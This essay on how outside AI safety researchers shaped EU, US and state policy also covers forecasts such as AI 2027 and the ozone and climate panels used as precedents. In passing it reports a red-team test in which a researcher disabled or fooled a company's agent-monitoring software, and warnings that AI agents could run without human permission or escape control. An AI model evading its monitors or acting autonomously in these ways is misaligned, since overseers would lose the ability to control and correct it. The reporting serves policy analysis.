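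The European Union then gave the practice legal weight. Its AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gave few details on how. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, after consulting hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups. Bengio chaired one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who was first author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of another.

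The Code, published in July 2025, asks developers of these models to write a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each model, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Outside researchers had more direct influence at this step than at any earlier one because they wrote the text. However, they were filling in the details of duties that legislators had agreed in 2023, and the Commission could reject what they wrote. METR has since taken on a contract to help the AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, so it now advises the body that enforces the rules.

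California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to have safety frameworks. The clause of the California law that looks closest to outside research requires these frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. In early 2025, when most rules still applied to products on sale, METR and Apollo Research each argued that models can be dangerous before release. Few other people were making that argument, so the two groups are plausible sources, though senators' staff could also have heard it from the companies.

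### Companies that write their own standard

One objection is that companies helped write the standard they must now follow. A law that requires a developer to follow its own framework lets the developer decide how strict the law is. Companies often describe their thresholds in words such as "severe", which nobody can measure.

AI companies can also rewrite their promises. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic allows itself to lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in 2025. Such a clause may be reasonable for one company, since holding back alone does little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model. But if every company has one, the least careful developer can set the standard for the rest.

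Defenders of the approach reply that legislators knew too little in 2023 to write good technical rules, and that companies had to try the practice before anyone could require it. Publication also gives outsiders written commitments to hold a company to. Under SB 53, a large developer that significantly changes its framework has to publish the new version within 30 days and explain why it made the change.

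Some evidence suggests that safety frameworks change what companies do. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people make weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the same treatment for three models, in both cybersecurity and biology. The companies might have taken some of these steps anyway to protect their reputations, but they had written down in advance what they would do, which made awkward results harder to ignore.

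The objection is therefore strong against the American state laws, which let the developer decide most of what a framework contains. It is weaker against the European rules, because the AI Office can find a framework inadequate even if the company has followed it exactly.

### Who told the White House about Mythos

In 2026, the US government turned back towards AI testing. If outside groups' work influences governments, it should have contributed to this change. Companies and frightening events may have caused it instead. The arrival of Claude Mythos is a good test of these explanations because the dates are fairly clear.

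When Anthropic restricted the model in April, it said it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with American officials. The company was therefore almost certainly the White House's first detailed source on those abilities, though officials may have checked its statements with the intelligence agencies.

Government testers could confirm some of this. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own results about a week after the announcement. The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, was unable to take the lead. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre hired a new director in April and the government fired him within days.

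Outside reviews came later. On 8 May, METR published its time horizon for an early version of Mythos, which covered general software work more than hacking. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model's hacking skill. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. By then Trump had already cancelled one signing ceremony. The dates therefore rule out the claim that outside tests of Mythos caused the June order, unless the testers briefed officials privately.

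Safety frameworks don't explain the episode either, since Anthropic said its own policy had not required it to restrict Mythos. If outside groups contributed, they did so earlier and in a more general way. By 2026 companies routinely tested models for dangerous abilities before release, and officials understood what these tests were. Without routine testing, Anthropic might have discovered the danger later or explained it less convincingly. Nobody can say how much later, because the company had its own reasons to test.

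ABC News reports that Trump asked companies in the autumn to police themselves after alarming accounts of AI systems eluding their makers' control. METR had given a relevant warning in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from a company that was looking for it. METR expected more robust operations of this kind to become much more plausible within months.

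Officials did not act on the warning until something had gone wrong. The Senate then asked METR for an explanation. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on OpenAI's hacking incident. Trump and the companies had signed the accord the day before, so the testimony cannot have shaped it.

### The auditors in the accord

The accord's 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors came out of a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, according to Stan. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

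Researchers had argued for outside audits for at least six years. In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, led a large group that proposed work on third-party auditing, and he later founded a nonprofit to promote it. In 2022 Deborah Raji, who later criticised the safety network in Politico, set out a design for outside audits with colleagues. In March 2025 METR advised the Trump administration to prepare for external oversight of developers' safety plans above some threshold of scale. Audits had support from people who disagreed about which dangers matter most, which probably made officials less suspicious of audits than of licensing.

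But the pledge resembles accounting law more than most of these proposals do. It asks the auditor to check a company's controls, whereas the researchers generally also wanted outsiders to test the models. The closest precedent is METR's pilot study in the spring, which examined company-wide safeguards instead of a single model and covered four of the six companies that signed. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its agents, and could disable or fool it with modest effort. No published evidence shows that the accord's drafters had this work in mind.

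METR may not benefit from the demand it helped create. Companies normally pay the auditors they hire, and METR has not accepted money from AI companies, although it uses free computing credits from them. Commercial firms have no such rule. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the accord's auditing pledge and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from a requirement that auditors be accredited, but her question is fair. METR has helped launch a forum of outside testers that could eventually answer it.

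A company that agrees to an outside audit may still limit what the auditor can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. The report gives them more assurance than the company's word alone would, but much less than a regulator would need to rely on an audit.

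The accord says it may make sense over time to turn its four practices into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Frontier safety frameworks took about two years to go from company policy to state law. If Congress turns audits into law in the same way, the companies' choices this winter could become the model for the legal requirement.

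### A testing centre that stopped publishing

The United States has a public body that could do some of this testing. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The director who took over after the April dismissal resigned within months, and the centre has had only an acting head since.

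Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both might happen, but the public can't tell whether either has, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why it stopped.

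Outside tests are now more valuable to Congress, state regulators and the public because the main official source has gone silent. A state official who wants to know whether a developer's framework is adequate has to rely on the company, Britain's institute or groups such as METR. It is less clear that the White House wants more outside testing. It has its own classified process for assessing hacking ability, and *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

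Outside groups would struggle to replace the centre. METR says it has limited capacity, skips some models entirely, and usually needs one to two weeks or more for a single time-horizon measurement. It also had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. The theft did not involve unreleased systems, but companies and intelligence agencies may now be slower to trust a small nonprofit with the models that most need testing.

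## Forecasts and scenarios

Tests measure what existing AI models can do. Officials writing a law that takes effect in two years also need some idea of what models will be able to do by then, and outside forecasters try to provide it.

A forecast can affect a decision by changing when officials expect something to happen. A minister who expects AI to outperform human researchers in 2028 rather than 2050 has to act now instead of leaving the problem to her successors. A forecast can also help officials imagine an outcome. Few have thought through what a government would do in the week after a company found that its best model had been deceiving it, and a story can lead them through that week. Forecasts can also give people who disagree the same events to argue about. Most of these effects are what Weiss called enlightenment.

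### Stories, trends and panels

A scenario report describes one possible future in detail. It shows how events might cause one another, but they will almost certainly not unfold exactly as described. A trend extrapolation projects a measured quantity forward, such as METR's time horizons, and will be wrong if the trend changes. An aggregated forecast combines many people's probabilities, usually from a tournament or a standing panel. Combining them tends to cancel individual errors, but not errors that everyone shares.

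A simple extrapolation appears in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project. It predicts when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The authors start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed at 20:

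(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, and log<sub>2</sub> 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

That gives May 2028. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method biased the result downwards. With an uplift of 1.2, the same calculation gives about 33 months, or spring 2029. The forecast therefore shifts by about a year depending on a figure that nobody has measured well.

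In the best-known tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked people about threats to humanity. Hadshar (2023) writes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting political events) took part for four months. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. An official who saw only the average of the two would not know that the groups disagreed.

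### How *AI 2027* was written

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, is the scenario that reached the most senior officials. Kokotajlo, its lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI and in 2021 had written a scenario covering the years to 2026 that held up well. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and that they threw the draft away and started again many times.

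They also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies during an AI crisis. Later exercises brought the total to more than thirty. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the players included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies. Hundreds of people reviewed the text, a forecasting company supplied independent estimates, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

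In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own AI research. China has fewer chips, so it pools its companies' research and steals OpenBrain's model. By April 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, follows within the year. In the ending written first, the race continues and the AI wipes out humanity. In a more hopeful branch added later, the company slows down.

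### What Vance said

On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo (Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Six days later it published his next interview, with Vice President JD Vance. Vance said he was worried about the dangers of AI and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). He did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

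Ross Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He also said that the government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Pope would.

Some people who want a slowdown took this as a success, because Vance belonged to an administration that disliked AI regulation and still did not dismiss a pause. He questioned whether China would stop too, and they thought an agreement with inspections might resolve that doubt. Others thought the argument for racing China had prevailed, because nobody could promise Vance that China would stop, so his condition in practice meant continuing AI development.

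The race reading has more support outside the interview. In Paris that February, two months before the scenario appeared, Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that America was perhaps one or two years ahead of China and might never regain its lead if it lost it, according to TheBlaze. But the interview is weak evidence for either reading, because Douthat had raised both the pause and the arms race in his question.

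Asked whether AI would transform the economy during his term, Vance said he expected fairly slow change and compared AI to cash machines, which he said had not put bank tellers out of work. Someone who had accepted the dates in *AI 2027* would not have said that. *AI 2027* may have helped him imagine a loss of control, but it doesn't seem to have changed how soon he expects AI to transform the economy.

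Vance's later unease has a different source. In September 2026 he told a Christian podcaster that he sensed some "spiritual dark energy" around AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) connects this with his discomfort at people treating AI as a person. That discomfort is much closer to his earlier worry, in Rome, about teenagers who prefer chatbots to one another than to anything in the scenario.

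### Looking for a decision

Like Vance, Dean Ball knew the work. According to Kokotajlo, Ball read a draft and liked it. Ball joined the White House science office in April 2025 and became the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, which came out in July.

The plan did not slow AI development, but it did back research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of the most capable models for national security risks. Ball had his own views on these subjects, though, and other groups had already asked for similar measures. The Center for AI Policy, whose briefings to Congress had limited results, had recommended that the plan include security audits and research on explaining AI systems. The center's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* then presented the scenario as a reason to adopt these recommendations. This was hardly independent support, since Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote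 the scenario, had founded the center.

Congress talked more openly about the subject that summer. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and announced a bill to that effect. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said such remarks would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. *AI 2027* may have contributed, since staffers had played the exercises. But Krishnamoorthi used a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate AI escaping human control, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a blog post on the hearing. In the same weeks, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws.

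No later decision fits the scenario better. Press accounts of the June 2026 order do not mention the AI Futures Project. A staff member who took part in a tabletop exercise may have written something differently as a result, but nobody has shown that this happened.

*AI 2027* did become a common reference, even for its opponents. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly through society, as earlier technologies did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain their view partly by comparing it with *AI 2027*, and they say a middle ground between the two is hard to find. Vance's remark about bank tellers was closer to their account, though he gave no sign of having read it.

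### How the dates moved

The authors have revised their dates several times, and the year 2027 has gone out of their forecasts and come back.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI codes better than any human | Early 2027, as the most likely course |
| Around the end of 2025 | AI replaces a company's software engineers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
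| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers, a harder step | 2027 (all the authors) |

Newspapers reported the first revision as a retreat. The *Guardian*'s headline described a leading expert as delaying AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that reporters were comparing a mode with a median. The mode is the most likely date, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. When a forecaster thinks AI might take decades longer than expected, the median falls well after the mode. Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast had a median of January 2030 and a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

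The objection is right, but the forecast dates did change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to METR's new measurements and the quality of recent coding models. The November change was larger. METR had judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that pace at under 4%.

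The forecast's new dates depend heavily on METR's redacted report on Anthropic, so an official who wants to check them cannot see much of the evidence behind them.

### The record on accuracy

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Many of the questions came from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

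| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
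| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected little effect on output or jobs so far.

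The forecasts in *AI 2027* have held up well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August they had raised this to between 70% and 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

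Todd's scoring is informal. He chose the questions, and several measure the same underlying trend, so the misses are not independent. He says he went wrong mainly because he didn't know in early 2025 whether the previous year's fast progress would last. Forecasts for a single year look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a survey that predicted end-of-2025 test scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters were 20 points too low on a hacking test.

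The institute's own tournament is consistent with Todd's view. In 2022, its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

### Whether officials reward accuracy

An official who chose AI advisers by their past accuracy would have picked the superforecasters, whose AI forecasts were the least accurate. Their skill at predicting elections and wars evidently did not transfer to a technology improving this fast.

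*AI 2027* advertised its authors' forecasting records, which probably helped it get attention. But Vance had read it within seven weeks of its publication, before anyone could check its main predictions. By the time AI progress had largely matched the pace the authors expected, the administration was attacking "doomers". The authors' record may have made them more credible with some staff, but it has not visibly led to a decision in their favor.

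Congress also hears forecasts that carry weight because of who made them. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* supported its case for watching AI companies by quoting the dates that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given for human-level AI. Their forecasts turned out to be fairly accurate, but the witness could not have known that, and the executives had products to sell.

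It is also unclear how officials use the probabilities they are given. In a 1951 estimate, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, had meant odds of about 65%. He later found that the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant anything from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now attach number ranges to such words. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80%.

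Experiments suggest that expressing uncertainty in numbers affects readers' judgments. In a 2017 study, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals invented cases that expressed the same uncertainty in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. It is hard to say which way this would push AI policy, because people disagree about whether continuing or stopping AI development is the risky action.

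The Brazilian officials who moved their estimates towards a study's result were learning about a programme that had already been tried, but no such result supports a forecast of AI in 2028. Nobody seems to have run a trial that shows officials AI forecasts and then tracks their decisions. State legislators, who have already been subjects in a randomised experiment using emails about AI, would be suitable for one.

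### Putting a number on Anthropic's delay

Forecasts can also help people judge the value of a decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay in training the company's next model. The delay is at least six weeks and affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei (2026) also promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later models. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

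The next day the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), which estimates how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Postpone one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
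| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The first number is small because staff and AI agents keep finding better methods during the pause, and the postponed model benefits from them when training starts. Lifland thought the forecasting model somewhat underestimated this delay. The estimates for the waits assume that companies observe them for every improvement throughout the period of rapid progress, which is much more than Anthropic has promised.

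These figures come from a group whose model, three weeks earlier, had failed to predict the current pace. The exact numbers of days therefore deserve little trust, but the ranking is more reliable because it depends mostly on whether research continues during the delay, and Anthropic has said that it does. The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a similar conclusion without a model. He compares Anthropic to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who is going 90 km/h and offers to slow to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

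The estimates came too late to affect Anthropic's announcement. They could matter to legislators considering the proposed waiting period, because they suggest that a short pause in training would be a poor substitute for that period. They also partly answer the complaint in *Enough about AI timelines* that people almost never state forecasts in terms of what anyone could do. Estimates of delay compare actions directly, even when the dates behind them are doubtful.

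### Vivid stories and the race with China

Critics of scenarios say that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. People tend to overestimate that chance. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that America and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone.

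In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he and his co-authors on the *AI 2027* scenario tried to choose the most likely course on the large questions, then had to fill in details that they knew were improbable. He thinks they gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% to the specific goals that the AI develops in the story. After a critic's review, they also admitted that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of their model.

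Kokotajlo defended writing scenarios on a Lawfare podcast, saying that very few people think about superintelligence through concrete stories, although events could move very fast if it arrives. The details also let others check the work. Todd could compare *AI 2027* with reality because it predicted specific revenue figures and test scores, whereas a warning that AI "may advance rapidly" can never be wrong. These are good reasons to write scenarios, but they are less help to an official with one evening to read, who will remember the stolen model better than the percentages.

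A forecast can also speed up the race it warns about. If officials learn that superintelligence may be two years away and that China is close behind, they may decide to get there first. In the story, China steals the American model, and even in the hopeful ending an American company reaches superintelligence first. At the June 2025 hearing, the lobbyist Mark Beall told Congress that America was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one for superintelligence (Beall (2025)). A member who had thought only about the commercial race could easily have left wanting to win the race for superintelligence too.

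*AI 2027* did not start the AI race. Washington was already racing, with chip controls dating from 2022, and Vance gave his Paris speech before the scenario came out. In its ending, the winner of such a race also loses control of its AI along with everyone else. Still, the scenario may have made the prize look nearer to some readers.

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario that proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare.

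Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Vance also made a lasting pause depend on China, but he wanted to know what China would do before America stopped.

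## Scientific assessment panels: ozone, climate and AI

An official who dislikes one AI forecast can usually find an expert with a different one. Governments sometimes respond by setting up a scientific assessment panel. They ask a large group of experts, including people who disagree in public, to write one account of what the field knows, what it doesn't know and where experts disagree. If negotiators accept the account, they can move on from the science to arguing about what to do and who should pay.

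Outside research groups can supply a panel with authors, reviewers and findings. If the panel accepts a nonprofit's measurement, ministers receive it with the approval of experts their own governments nominated, rather than as one group's claim. The usual model is the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which the founders of the UN's climate panel tried to copy.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

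In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They are so stable that they drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light finally breaks them up and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

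Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules.

In June 1975 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in a full-page newspaper advertisement to stop making them if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. *The role of expertise in governance processes*, by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, describes how Rowland campaigned for controls in lectures and hearings while industry replied that nobody had proved anything. In 1977 Congress passed a law that let regulators act without proof, on a "reasonable expectation" of harm, and the United States soon banned CFCs in most spray cans. Christie's *The scientific consensus* (2009) quotes a judgment that scientists in 1978 agreed only that CFCs were a potentially serious but unconfirmed danger.

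Europe did much less. By 1980, governments and agencies had published six or seven separate assessments within about two years, and opponents of controls could point to the differences between them. Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, decided to replace them with a single assessment. He described how he did this in a 1995 interview with Grundmann, published by the climate blog Klimazwiebel (2015). When a colleague who worked for the British government said he couldn't join a NASA project, Watson got the World Meteorological Organization to sponsor it. UN, German and British bodies also sponsored the 1985 edition. The sponsors could suggest authors but did not choose them or review the text.

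About 150 scientists worked on that edition, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Watson recalled that once people met, some of their differences "almost seemed to disappear". Their models gave different estimates of how much ozone the world would lose and where, but in every model chlorine reduced ozone high in the atmosphere. Watson refused for years to say publicly whether governments should regulate CFCs, because he thought nobody would trust an assessment whose chairman had taken a side.

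In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding the work, and American chemical companies paid for it because they wanted the question answered. When treaty talks opened in December 1986, the United States wanted deep cuts in CFCs and the European Community resisted them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later testified that his team had come across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*).

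In April 1987 the UN Environment Programme had modellers from several countries run the same control options through their models. The results agreed closely enough to show that freezing CFC use at existing levels would not protect the ozone layer. In September governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

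Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before anyone had shown that ozone loss extended beyond Antarctica. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss over the populated middle latitudes. The models did not predict any global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international review of the measurements, did not report until March 1988 that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined. The panel's finding came too late to explain the treaty, but it may explain why governments soon strengthened it. They eventually extended the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90 and agreed to phase most of them out.

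### Scientists, the ozone hole and DuPont

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas, who had interviewed more than 35 people, credited an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and policymakers with influencing the timing and strictness of controls on the chemicals. He argued that its members persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation for every other government and company.

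UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people Haas had in mind, including Rowland, Molina and Watson, as well as Benedick and his superior at the State Department. This makes Haas's claim harder to test, because a community that includes the man who negotiated the treaty is almost bound to have influenced the treaty. For outside researchers, the harder question is how the university chemists won over officials like Benedick. Benedick said that science was indispensable, but he also had reason to present his treaty as a triumph of reason over commercial interests.

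Karen Litfin doubted that scientific agreement could explain the ozone treaty, because scientists agreed on so little. She gave more weight to the ozone hole and to framing. *Science backs the politically correct* (India Environment Portal, 1995), a review of her book, calls framing central to her approach. Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric scientist, told Congress that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem could be half as big or twice as big. American officials saw this kind of uncertainty as a reason to act, and European officials as a reason to wait.

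Negotiators officially left the ozone hole out of the talks because nobody had yet explained it. Watson said the hole was irrelevant "on paper" to the American position but probably very important to the Europeans, to whom he had shown satellite images. This made him nervous because he expected the whole effort to backfire if governments used the hole to justify the treaty and the hole turned out to be natural.

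Litfin is probably right that the scientific assessments were not enough to bring Europe to a deal. But a precautionary policy still needs evidence of a risk. American officials could defend acting early because the chemistry was sound and every model agreed on the direction of the effect, and Watson's assessment had documented that agreement.

A third explanation is commercial. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986. That year it came out in favour of an international cap on the growth of emissions, and many observers suspected that it wanted a market for its new products. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that the spray-can ban had reduced American companies' sales and that they wanted European rivals to face the same rules.

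But in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told senators who had asked the company to keep its 1975 promise that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. This is the best evidence in the ozone case that an assessment changed a decision, because the company had stated its view of the evidence days before the report, and the substitutes it was already developing can't explain the timing.

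The panel attributed the Antarctic ozone losses mainly to man-made chlorine, but said only that gases such as CFCs might account for some or all of the smaller decline elsewhere. Benedick says the panel implicated CFCs beyond dispute and Grundmann says it reached no consensus on causes, and each is partly right.

Falkner's explanation works best for the years after 1987, when governments had to decide how fast to phase out each chemical. No government considered running its own search for substitutes, so ministers learned what was feasible from the companies developing them. DuPont expanded production of HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and the American-based industry alliance warned against phasing them out hastily. Britain's ICI moved faster to HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and European governments then argued for stricter limits on HCFCs, a position that followed from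 their own companies' products.

### Climate: stronger agreement, weaker controls

In October 1985 scientists met at Villach in Austria, speaking for themselves, not their governments. They concluded that the world could warm in the first half of the twenty-first century by more than it ever had in human history, and that governments should begin to think about a treaty. A small, largely self-selected advisory group then continued the work.

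Benedick says that in 1987 he proposed a formal international body on climate, similar to the ozone assessments. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental rules liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups disliked it for the same reason. The result was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988.

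Governments nominate the IPCC's authors, who review the published research and state how likely they think each finding is, using terms with fixed numerical ranges. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must all accept the wording. Bert Bolin, the first chairman, said that many countries, especially poorer ones, would not trust assessments in which they had taken no part. A government that has approved a sentence also finds it hard to dispute that sentence in later negotiations.

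The procedure can keep useful findings out of a summary. In 2014 a draft summary included figures that grouped countries by income to show where emissions were growing. Delegates removed them because some governments feared that others would use the figures against them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

Scientific agreement grew stronger with each IPCC report. In 2021 the panel called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. By then, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked industrial countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5%, but the United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target.

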